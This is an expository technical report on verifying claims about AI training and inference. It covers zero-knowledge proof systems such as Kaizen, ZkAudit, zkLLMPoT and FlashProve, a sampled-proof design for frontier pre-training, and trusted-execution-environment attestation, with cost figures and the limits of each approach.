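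Later systems can handle neural networks, including Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey of such methods, explains how Kaizen keeps its proofs small. The proof for each training step shows that the trainer calculated that step correctly and had a valid proof for the step before. An auditor therefore needs to check only the last proof, however long the training was. Kaizen's final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check.

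| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 10 minutes for the whole training, plus about an hour for commitments |
| zkDL | 8-layer image classifier, 10 million weights | Under 1 second per batch of 64 images |
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per batch |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 image classifier, 3.5 million weights | Up to 5.5 minutes per image |

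The systems use different networks and hardware, and their proofs cover different operations, so the table does not show which system is best. For example, zkDL's time is short partly because it runs on a GPU and leaves out softmax.

The cost per step looks modest until we multiply it by the number of steps. At 15 minutes per step, a Kaizen proof of 100,000 steps would take

$$100{,}000 \times 15 \text{ minutes} = 25{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

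or almost three years. With batches of 16 images, this covers only 32 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, for a model with 10 million weights. Dividing the work among several machines might shorten the wait, but it would not reduce the total computation.

Srivastava and colleagues use rounding logs to let an auditor repeat a training run exactly. They calculated that their method is about 220 times more efficient per step than Kaizen, but their auditor has to see the data and the weights. For a small model, that factor is a rough measure of the efficiency lost by keeping both secret.

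Fine-tuning is a more realistic use because it needs fewer steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving 1,000 steps would take 250 hours, or about ten days. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that proving the fine-tuning of an image classifier with ZkAudit could cost as little as $282 in cloud computing, with accuracy within 1% of ordinary training. They ran the full training but only estimated the cost of the proofs. Their largest image dataset contains 15,557 pictures of skin diseases. At 328 seconds per image, the slowest setting they tested, a single machine would need about 59 days to prove one pass through it.

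### What an auditor may conclude from a proof of training

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its patients' records and gives the auditor a valid proof of training. The auditor can conclude that the committed records, and no others, went through the declared steps and led to the committed weights. This is a much stronger conclusion than the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues can support. Those tests could miss a small amount of undeclared data, but even one undeclared record in a batch would make the proof's equations fail.

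The proof covers only the hospital's own training run. It does not show what the public model was trained on before the hospital downloaded it, so the proof would still be valid if that model had already learned from the same patients' records. The auditor also has to make sure that the model in use has the committed weights, since the hospital could prove the training of one model and install another.

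The proof also does not show whether the committed records are genuine or properly cleared. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit does not protect against data manipulated to influence the model.

Some trainers will object that a proof of training reveals too much, because the auditor needs to know which procedure the equations describe. In zkDL, both sides agree in advance on the network's structure, the number of steps, the learning rates and the rule for updating the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this effectively makes the training process, often a trade secret, public.

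### Asking questions about data that nobody may see

After training, a trainer using ZkAudit can answer questions about the committed data and prove that the answers are correct. The proof of training and the proof of each answer refer to the same commitments, so the trainer cannot train on one dataset and answer questions about another.

For example, a photographer may want to know whether a company trained on one of her pictures. Software converts her picture and each training image into lists of numbers that describe their features. The company then proves that none of the training images resembles hers, without showing her any of them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on 1,020 pictures of flowers at a cost of $108, or about 10 cents per image.

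This can support the hardest kind of claim to verify, that the trainer did *not* use something, because the proof of training accounts for every step and the audit covers every committed example. But the answer depends on the measure of similarity, which might treat a heavily edited copy as a different picture, or an independently taken photograph of the same flower as a copy. Cost would also be a problem for large datasets. If it grew in proportion to the number of images, a single question about a billion of them would cost more than $100 million.

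The researchers also tried two audits on a small system that recommends films:

- One estimated where a given film ranked among the system's recommendations, to show whether the operator was hiding it. An estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points cost $0.42, and one accurate to within 1 point cost $10.59.
- The other measured how the recommendations would change if the training data or settings were different. This required a second proved training run and cost $8,456 in total.

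They compare the second figure with the $13 million that a company in the S&P 500 stock index pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison understates what the method would cost a large company, whose system would learn from far more data than the film system's 900,000 ratings.

The trainer can refuse to answer some questions. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle ask for a function that prints the training data, and that the trainer could refuse. A regulator that wanted to rely on such audits would have to decide beforehand which questions a trainer must answer.

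### Proofs of a score

Liang and colleagues leave the training run out of the proof altogether. Their system, zkLLMPoT, which they presented in October 2026, proves how well a finished language model does on a test:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor send the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the score.

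The order matters because a trainer that saw the texts first could train the model on them, and a good score would then mean little.

A proof of a score covers a single run of the model on a text. It needs no gradients or weight updates, so the computation required does not depend on the length of training. For a text of 512 tokens, the researchers report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes under half a second. The trainer also has to commit to the weights once, which would take about half an hour for the largest model.

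Liang and colleagues got these figures by timing the main operations separately, using artificial inputs of the right size, and adding up the results, so they are not yet measurements of a complete proof. The totals leave out any operation they did not time. A text of 512 tokens is also shorter than 400 words, so an auditor would need many of them for a reliable score. For the 13-billion-weight model, 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours to prove.

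The auditor can conclude that the committed model reached the stated score on those texts. This is useful if a company claims that fine-tuning gave its model a certain skill. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A proof of the score could easily confirm that difference, but it would not show which biomedical texts the trainer used or whether the trainer had permission to use them.

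The auditor could also ask for the model's loss on Mrs Smith's record. Liang and colleagues list this kind of membership test as a possible check. The proof would guarantee that the company reported the loss correctly, which helps if the company keeps the weights secret, but the test's false positive rate would still be unknown.

A zero-knowledge proof of a model's score hides the model from the auditor, but the trainer still sees the test texts once the auditor sends them and could train its next model on them. The trials with Google's Gemini model aimed to hide the test from the trainer.

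### Proofs of an answer

*Anthropic's Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. Users of an online service normally cannot tell whether the company, or an intermediary that passes requests between companies, has switched to a cheaper model. With FlashProve, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches a proof to each answer.

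Anthropic's researchers and their partners at universities and companies tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

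This is a big advance, since the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). But proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it. A provider that proved only one answer in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 10% to its GPU time. Users could then rely on the other 999 only if the provider had not known in advance which answer it would have to prove.

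FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), so it cannot yet handle long documents or conversations. The speed of 110 tokens per second applies when the GPU proves 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. A single request runs at about 17 tokens per second and takes about one minute.

A system that handles 400 billion weights may seem close to proving the training of a large model, but answering a question is a much easier task to prove, for several reasons:

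- Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, and the proof has to cover only those.
- The weights stay the same from one answer to the next. The provider spends 39 minutes on a commitment that is then good for about 16 million requests. During training, the weights change at every step.
- The tests used weights stored as 4-bit numbers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues explain that training needs more precise arithmetic than answering does.
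- An answer involves no gradients or weight updates.

Such a proof shows an auditor that the committed model gave the answer. On its own, it provides no evidence about the training data, but it is more useful when the auditor knows something else about the same commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports one such use that participants discussed at a workshop on verification. If independent evaluators have tested a model, a proof of which version is running shows whether their results still apply.

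In the same way, if the hospital's proof of training ended with a commitment to the model, and each answer came with a proof for that same commitment, the auditor would know that the hospital had not installed a different model. ZkAudit already links training to later audits this way. But ZkAudit, zkLLMPoT and FlashProve use different arithmetic and different kinds of commitment, so nobody can combine them without changes.

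### Mistakes in the proof system

The mathematical guarantee applies to a proof system as its designers describe it, but the auditor runs a program that implements it. If the program leaves out an equation or checks something incorrectly, a false claim may pass even though the theory is correct. The auditor may also have to trust how others prepared the system. One version of ZkAudit depends on public numbers that more than 75 participants generated together, and it is secure as long as at least one of them was honest. Another version doesn't need such numbers.

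Researchers increasingly use machine-checked proofs to guard against mistakes. They write the security argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. Constantin reports that Anthropic's team had a particular reason to do this, because its AI model Claude helped build FlashProve and people may find Claude's choices hard to review.

The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. According to Pogorelec, they also released two programs that check FlashProve's proofs. One, written in C++, is fast enough for everyday use. The other, written in Lean, is slow but has a machine-checked guarantee that it accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The two programs agreed on every proof in the tests.

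A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but human reviewers still have to check that it means what its readers think it means. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the technical report, the Lean version and the running code all describe exactly the same system, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the report and the code. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally checked. A mistake in it could expose the provider's weights, though it should not let a false claim through, because the checking program would still reject the claim.

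Rahul Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, reached a similar view in a separate project. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, he describes a tool the company Succinct developed to add the zero-knowledge property to existing proof systems. The tool relied on 30 pages of new mathematics that outside experts had not yet reviewed, so Succinct had Claude translate the main theorems into Lean. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough review by other cryptographers.

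## What would it take to prove a full frontier training run, and what would the proof leave out?

Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a complete training run for a leading AI model. A design published in June 2026 might make one practical, because the trainer would prove only a random sample of the training. Its designers have measured a few of its parts but have not built the whole system. Even a valid proof would not show whether the data were genuine or whether the trainer had a right to use them.

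### Two estimates of the cost

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report, estimates that zero-knowledge proofs of training take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving a three-month run would take the same computers about 125,000 years. According to the report, such proofs would probably also reveal the model's architecture.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this estimate reflects the usual way of building such proofs, not a limit of zero-knowledge proofs themselves. They expect their own design to add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training and to keep the architecture secret.

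The first figure is for proofs that cover the whole computation, while the second is for keeping records of the whole run and proving small parts of it. The designers calculate that proving every multiplication in a single training step would take around 100,000 times as much work as their sampled proof of that step, so most of the saving comes from proving less. This design can miss a false step, as can an auditor who reruns random steps, but under this design the auditor never sees the data or the weights.

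### How the design works

The design covers pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text.

1. Before training, the trainer commits to a specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification describes every operation in a training step, including how the GPUs round numbers and how the software picks each batch.
2. The auditor picks random records from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
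3. During training, the trainer's software publishes fingerprints of six intermediate results in every layer at every step, linked in a chain.
4. Devices on the cables between the machines make separate fingerprints of the network traffic.
5. Once the trainer can no longer change the chain, the auditor reveals which steps to check. The auditor committed to a secret random number before training began, and this number determines the choice.
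6. The trainer loads the saved weights for a chosen step and repeats the step on its own GPUs. It then proves that the results follow the specification and match both sets of fingerprints.

The first commitment combines a hash of the specification with the Merkle roots of the data and the starting weights $w_0$:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}),\ \text{root}(\text{data}),\ \text{root}(w_0)\big)$$

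The auditor sees only the hash of the specification, but an outsider could still work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size from the public records.

The proof needs the network record because the trainer produces all the other evidence and could otherwise invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a run that never took place. A large model is spread over thousands of GPUs, so every training step sends numbers between machines. The proof has to match what the devices recorded of that traffic.

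In the stronger version, the auditor installs its own passive device, called a tap. In the weaker version, programmable network cards in the trainer's machines take the tap's place and sign their reports. The cards would be easier to add to existing data centres, but a government with enough resources might tamper with their software or supply chain. Both sides have to trust the tap, because it handles the raw traffic and releases only fingerprints. The designers' security analysis does not cover a tap that has been tampered with or that colludes with the trainer.

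The proof itself also relies on sampling. In a matrix multiplication, each entry in the result is a sum of thousands of products. The auditor picks 4,605 entries at random, and the proof recalculates only those. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

Unlike ZkAudit, this design lets the trainer keep its usual floating-point numbers, and the proof checks the GPU's rounding. The trainer must be able to repeat each step exactly, because a single digit rounded differently would change the fingerprint.

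### What the sample would catch

If 1% of all steps are false, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every false one. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the same auditor has a 1% chance of catching it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this "detection-grade" verification. It could expose large-scale cheating, but probably not a few harmful examples added to a single batch.

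The first use they have in mind is a limit on training compute. Each proof would carry a running total of the operations declared so far and would fail if the total exceeded the limit that the trainer had committed to. To hide computation, the trainer would have to use a larger model, more steps or more data than it declared. A larger model would not fit the committed weights or the specification, and extra steps would cause extra network traffic. If the trainer used $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, $Q$ random checks of the batches would catch it with probability

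$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Seven checks would give an auditor about a 99% chance of catching a trainer who used twice the declared data. If the trainer used only 10% more than declared, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same chance. The designers estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run, far less than verifying the whole procedure.

### Cost and schedule

The estimates are for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million. This is the designers' example of a set of checks for a run of 100,000 steps:

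| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of one proof | Number of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

These proofs would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of the budget. The 1 in 23,000 figure would not apply to them, because it assumes checks on 1,000 steps. If 1% of steps were false, ten full-step proofs would miss all the false ones about 90% of the time. The thousands of smaller proofs would reduce that chance, by an amount that depends on which part of a step was false. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, which on its own is more than the top of the 2% to 10% range.

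Most of the estimated 2% to 10% overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable. The designers measured this part using a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, and it rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192. It would probably be higher for longer texts. DeepSeek's experience with deterministic training makes this part of the estimate more believable.

The rest is less certain. An early version of the fingerprinting software slowed training by 1.6% to 3.3%, and the total assumes a better version will cut this to between 0.5% and 1.5%. The proving times assume a speed that the designers say may be optimistic and have not yet measured for this kind of calculation.

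Storage is also a difficulty, because one copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes. The cost estimate assumes that the trainer keeps only the last 100 copies, but the main security analysis assumes that the auditor reveals its choices after the whole run. The trainer would then need either all 100,000 copies (about 81,000 terabytes) or a way to recreate any of them exactly from checkpoints. The auditor could instead check the run in short stretches while the copies still exist, but that version needs a separate security analysis.

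Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept is possible in about 36 months if work on the open problems goes well, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that, with a serious effort, simple verification devices and a data centre that both sides have checked could be ready within a few years. If so, the zero-knowledge route may be no faster.

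### What the design does not cover

The design applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the FlashProve tests, is also a mixture of experts.

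In a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation depends on the router's choices during training, so the specification cannot fix it in advance. The trainer would have to commit to those choices as well and prove that they were correct. The choices also determine which machines exchange data, which makes the network record harder to interpret.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. In this later stage, the model writes answers and learns from their scores, so there is no finished dataset to commit to beforehand. The trainer would have to prove how the model produced each answer and where its score came from. If another model gave the scores, that model's training would need a proof too. The designers suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can decide whether an answer is right. Until someone extends the design, a company could prove its pre-training and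 then teach the model something dangerous in a stage the proof does not cover.

The design also does not cover training across several data centres, or traffic between GPUs inside one machine, which the taps cannot capture.

These gaps are among the thirteen open problems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list. They consider three others the most urgent:

- Nobody has proved the gradient calculation of a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1. The designers call this their riskiest milestone, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.
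- Attention is slow to compute in an exactly repeatable way. They want to bring the slowdown below 5% for texts of 8,000 tokens or more.
- The software that moves numbers between machines splits and combines them in ways that depend on its settings. The auditor needs a fixed rule for matching the recorded traffic to the numbers in the proof.

Faulty hardware could also cause false alarms. GPUs occasionally make errors that nobody notices, and the designers expect between a hundred and a thousand in a run of this size. If one occurs in a challenged step, an honest trainer's rerun will not match the fingerprints from the original run. If auditors excuse such mismatches, a dishonest trainer can pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors.

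### How other researchers see it

Published reactions have been cautious. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, call the proposal a research agenda and a blueprint, and cite it under a more modest title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*. They know of no published design that commits to the numbers in a training run as they cross the network.

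Their own measurements show that conventional proofs are still slow. They tested a system that proves LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to a model. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving one step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it. A design based on sampling would still need proofs for the sampled parts, though this result does not rule out such a design.

Xia and colleagues also cite a fine-tuning system that, like the new design, records intermediate results during training and checks a sample of them later. The system uses trusted hardware for these checks instead of zero-knowledge proofs, and it slowed training by 11% to 36%. This is the closest measured comparison, and the slowdown is larger than the 2% to 10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect.

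*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a rival design that also uses network taps and random checks. Its tentative first choice is to rerun the sampled work on isolated computers, and its second is to use zero-knowledge proofs, "if and when they mature". Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, where the proposal's research group presented its work, likewise treated evidence about training as a direction for future research.

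In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a request for funding to continue the project, one of the proposal's authors says the most likely failure is that no protocol turns out to be both affordable and robust against attack.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if researchers solved all these problems and a hospital presented a valid proof for every step of its training run, the proof would not show whether the content of the committed records was accurate. If the hospital had labelled a patient's scan "cleared for research", the label would be part of the committed data, and the proof would not show whether it was true.

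Trainers can build such labels into the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents proofs that fail if the trainer uses a record that a committed policy does not allow, or exceeds a quota in that policy. Without seeing the records, an auditor can confirm that the trainer followed the policy, but not that the labels were right.

Whether a label is true depends on something outside the computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge, an experiment or the web. It shows that, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, no zero-knowledge method works for all such computations. But if the source cryptographically signs each answer, such proofs are possible and can be efficient. The body that approves research on patient records could therefore sign every clearance, and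 the hospital could prove that each record had a valid signature without showing any of the records.

A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement is correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show which website the report came from, but not whether it was raining, so the auditor still has to decide whether to trust the source.

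A proof of the training run cannot establish whether the trainer obtained the data lawfully, so it could not have settled the dispute over Foresight, for example. To check that, an auditor would need the licences, consent terms and purchase records, and perhaps testimony from the people who collected the data.

Such documents may be confidential too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system could review sensitive material and release only a harmless final result, and estimated in 2025 that this was one to four years away. Such a system might read thousands of data licences without showing the auditor their terms. The report warns that the AI would have to resist manipulation, and that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy. A court or regulator would still have to decide what the law allows.

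The starting weights could also hide earlier training, because the hospital's commitment fixes their values but does not show where they came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not solved this problem. Their planned remedy needs public information about how the trainer generated the weights and rules exact enough for others to reproduce them. Open-1B's published seed is already evidence of this kind. If the hospital began with an existing model, that model would need its own proof of training.

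Finally, a proof covers only the run that the trainer declares. The same company could train a second model in another building, where the auditor has no taps. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence about the company's other computers. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed sensors that measure power use, which give a rough picture of what a data centre is doing and reveal few secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that trusted AI models search surveillance video of data centres for violations. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a property that the everyday use of finished models has and frontier training lacks. By checking for that property, an auditor could confirm that a data centre was not training a frontier model, and would not need to learn what else it was doing. The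 check would work only at sites the auditor already knew about.

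## Can trusted hardware vouch for a training run?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a chip that can produce a signed report of which program trained a model and on which data. Google's federated learning and OpenMined's trials both rely on TEEs. On a single machine, using one slows training only a little, whereas a zero-knowledge proof can take thousands of times as long as the training. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and whoever physically holds the machine, who in many audits is the trainer.

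### How a chip reports what it is running

The operator of an ordinary computer can read and change anything in its memory. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the features that chipmakers add to prevent this:

- The chip blocks other programs from part of its memory, or encrypts data before they leave the processor. The operator's software still manages the memory but sees only scrambled data.
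- When the protected environment starts up, the chip "measures" the software by hashing each piece before running it.
- The maker fuses a secret key into the chip, different for every chip.
- The chip issues an attestation, which is a signed report of the measurement.

The measurement is a single running value. If $m$ is the value so far and $c$ is the next piece of software, the chip calculates

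$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m, H(c))$$

where $H$ is a hash function. Changing any piece, or loading the pieces in a different order, leads to a different final value. The auditor works out the expected value from the agreed software and compares it with the one in the report.

The auditor also needs to know that a genuine chip signed the report. The maker certifies the chip's own key, and the chip uses that key to certify the one that signed the report, so the auditor can trace the signature back to the maker. To stop the trainer from reusing an old report, the auditor sends a new random number that the report must contain.

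Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected one program at a time, had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so a trainer can use its usual software. Several large cloud companies rent out such machines.

### One audit from start to finish

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol for testing a finished model when the trainer will not show its weights and the auditor will not show its test:

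1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions. The software that will run inside the TEE is public, so the trainer can inspect it too, and everyone can calculate its measurement.
2. The TEE starts up and creates a new pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting. The private key never leaves the TEE. An attestation links the public key to the measured software.
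3. The auditor and the trainer check the attestation. The auditor then encrypts the test, the trainer encrypts the weights, and both upload them.
4. The TEE runs the test in a closed-off area, so that neither the test code nor the model can interfere with the rest of the software.
5. Only one overall score comes out. A second attestation ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and goes into a public log.

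The service that later offers the model to the public can also run in a TEE. It compares the model's hash with the log before answering any query, so users can confirm that they are using the model the auditor tested.

The researchers built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, and tested it with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The model generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on a processor similar to the prototype's but without a TEE, and $5.80 in the TEE. Running without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and using the TEE slightly more than doubled it again.

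To fit the model into the TEE, the researchers also had to compress its weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An attested score for a compressed model may therefore not reflect the original's performance. The protocol includes an attested compression step, which shows that the compressed model came from the original but not that the two behave alike.

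### Adding GPUs

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU on the market with its own TEE. The GPU has its own key and issues its own attestation. The protected virtual machine on the main processor checks this attestation before it sends the GPU any data, and the two chips encrypt everything that passes between them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs.

Training on several GPUs generates a lot of this traffic. In the most common arrangement, each GPU works on part of the batch, and the GPUs then combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, count the work this creates. With $n$ GPUs, combining one set of gradients takes $2(n-1)$ rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If the software combines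 gradients $k$ times per training step, each GPU has to perform

$$4k(n-1)$$

encryptions and decryptions. For the largest version of GPT-2 on four GPUs, $k$ was 142, which gives 1,704 operations per step.

In the researchers' tests, protection made training on four GPUs 8.7 times slower on average and 41.6 times slower for this version of GPT-2. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger packages reduced the GPT-2 slowdown to about threefold. NVIDIA had not yet released suitable software for several GPUs, so the researchers had to imitate the encryption with their own software.

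Later measurements on real hardware are much better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection switched on and then off:

| Model | Time per step without protection | With protection | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
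| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

All of the added time in training came from encrypted traffic between GPUs. When the models answered questions instead, protection slowed them by 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with some standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they explain in detail where each slowdown arises, so others can check their results. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

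*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still describes the lack of support for several GPUs as the central limitation of this technology. The Blackwell measurements show that eight GPUs in one machine are no longer a problem, but leading models train on thousands of GPUs in many machines. A protected GPU cannot yet exchange data directly with the network card, so data sent between machines must pass through the main processors of both. This route is encrypted and carries only about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. They expect a new standard for connecting devices to allow direct exchange once hardware and drivers support it.

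### Attesting to facts about training

For a claim about training, the program inside the TEE trains the model, and the attestation covers what went in and what came out. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used this to support "property cards", short documents that describe a model or its data. Normally the developer writes such a card and readers have to take its word. In Laminator, a script in the TEE hashes the materials, carries out the training and writes the entry, and the chip signs it:

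$$\text{Sign}\big(H(\text{data}),\ H(\text{architecture}),\ H(\text{settings}),\ H(\text{weights})\big)$$

An auditor can check the signature without seeing the data or the weights. Other entries cover the make-up of the dataset, the model's accuracy and its individual answers. The auditor can combine entries that contain the same hash. For example, if one entry shows that half the patients in a dataset were women and another shows that a model was trained on that dataset, the auditor can conclude that half the patients in the model's training data were women.

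Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator by training six small models on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the running time of training that was already taking place in a TEE, on an ordinary processor without a GPU. The figure therefore excludes any slowdown from using the TEE or from not using a GPU. Training an image classifier with 14.7 million weights in this setup took almost 11 hours.

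*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using Intel's TDX and one H100. The training data for such models often do not fit into protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the trainer controls. If the TEE hashed the dataset only once, at the start, the trainer could alter it afterwards. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it enters protected memory.

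The software usually reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. PAL\*M avoids this by hashing each record $d_i$ together with its position $i$ and multiplying the results:

$$h(d_1, 1) \cdot h(d_2, 2) \cdots h(d_n, n) \bmod q$$

Here $q$ is a very large prime number, and "mod" means the remainder after dividing by it. For example, if the hashes are 3, 5 and 7 and $q = 11$, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, in whatever order we multiply them. If the trainer changed the record whose hash is 7 so that its hash became 8, the remainder would be 10.

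Training GPT-2 on a large collection of novels took 425 minutes with these checks and 401 without them. The difference was negligible for a dataset small enough to fit into protected memory. Fine-tuning three models with about 4 to 8 billion weights took at most 2.3% longer. The checks add a much larger share of time when the computation is light. Calculating statistics on the collection of novels took 9.6 hours instead of 5.5, although a trainer has to do this only once per dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work.

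Several parties usually work on a model before anyone uses it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that tracks a model from data preparation through training and testing to release. Each stage runs in a TEE and produces a signed record that includes the hash of the previous record, so an auditor can trace the model back and notice if a stage is missing. The researchers, who work at Intel, tried the system on the fine-tuning of BERT, an older language model, and of a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, it added less than 8% to the training time. It did not yet cover GPUs.

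A trainer whose GPUs have no TEE could still use the one in its main processor. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the TEE generates the noise for differential privacy and updates the weights, while an ordinary GPU calculates the gradients. The TEE then recalculates a random sample of the GPU's work. This would give an auditor evidence that the trainer had not tampered with the noise, without the long proving times of Confidential-DPproof. Like other random checks, this one could miss a few false calculations.

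These systems record their evidence differently, which makes work for an auditor who deals with many trainers. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, took over TRACE, a new standard that the security company OPAQUE had developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026), a TRACE record links the hardware environment, the software, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools that an AI agent used. Developers downloaded its software library nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but that figure does not show how many developers use it.

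The first version of TRACE covers AI agents and other confidential computing, not training runs. Its format could probably also carry statements about training, because it builds on general standards for attestation. An auditor would still need a separate agreement on what such a statement must contain.

### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation identifies the code and, if the designers included them, the data's fingerprints. Like a zero-knowledge proof, it does not show whether the data are genuine. Duddu and colleagues leave that question to outside organisations, which would examine datasets and sign certificates for them.

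The attested code may also be wrong, and Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty differential privacy program would still receive a valid attestation.

To find such mistakes, an auditor has to read the source code and then confirm that the measured program was built from it. The best way to confirm this is to rebuild the program from the same source and compare the hashes. Many programs come out slightly different each time they are built, so the developer has to prepare for this check. The measurement must also include every setting that affects the result. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found incomplete measurements to be a major source of weaknesses when it examined WhatsApp's private AI service.

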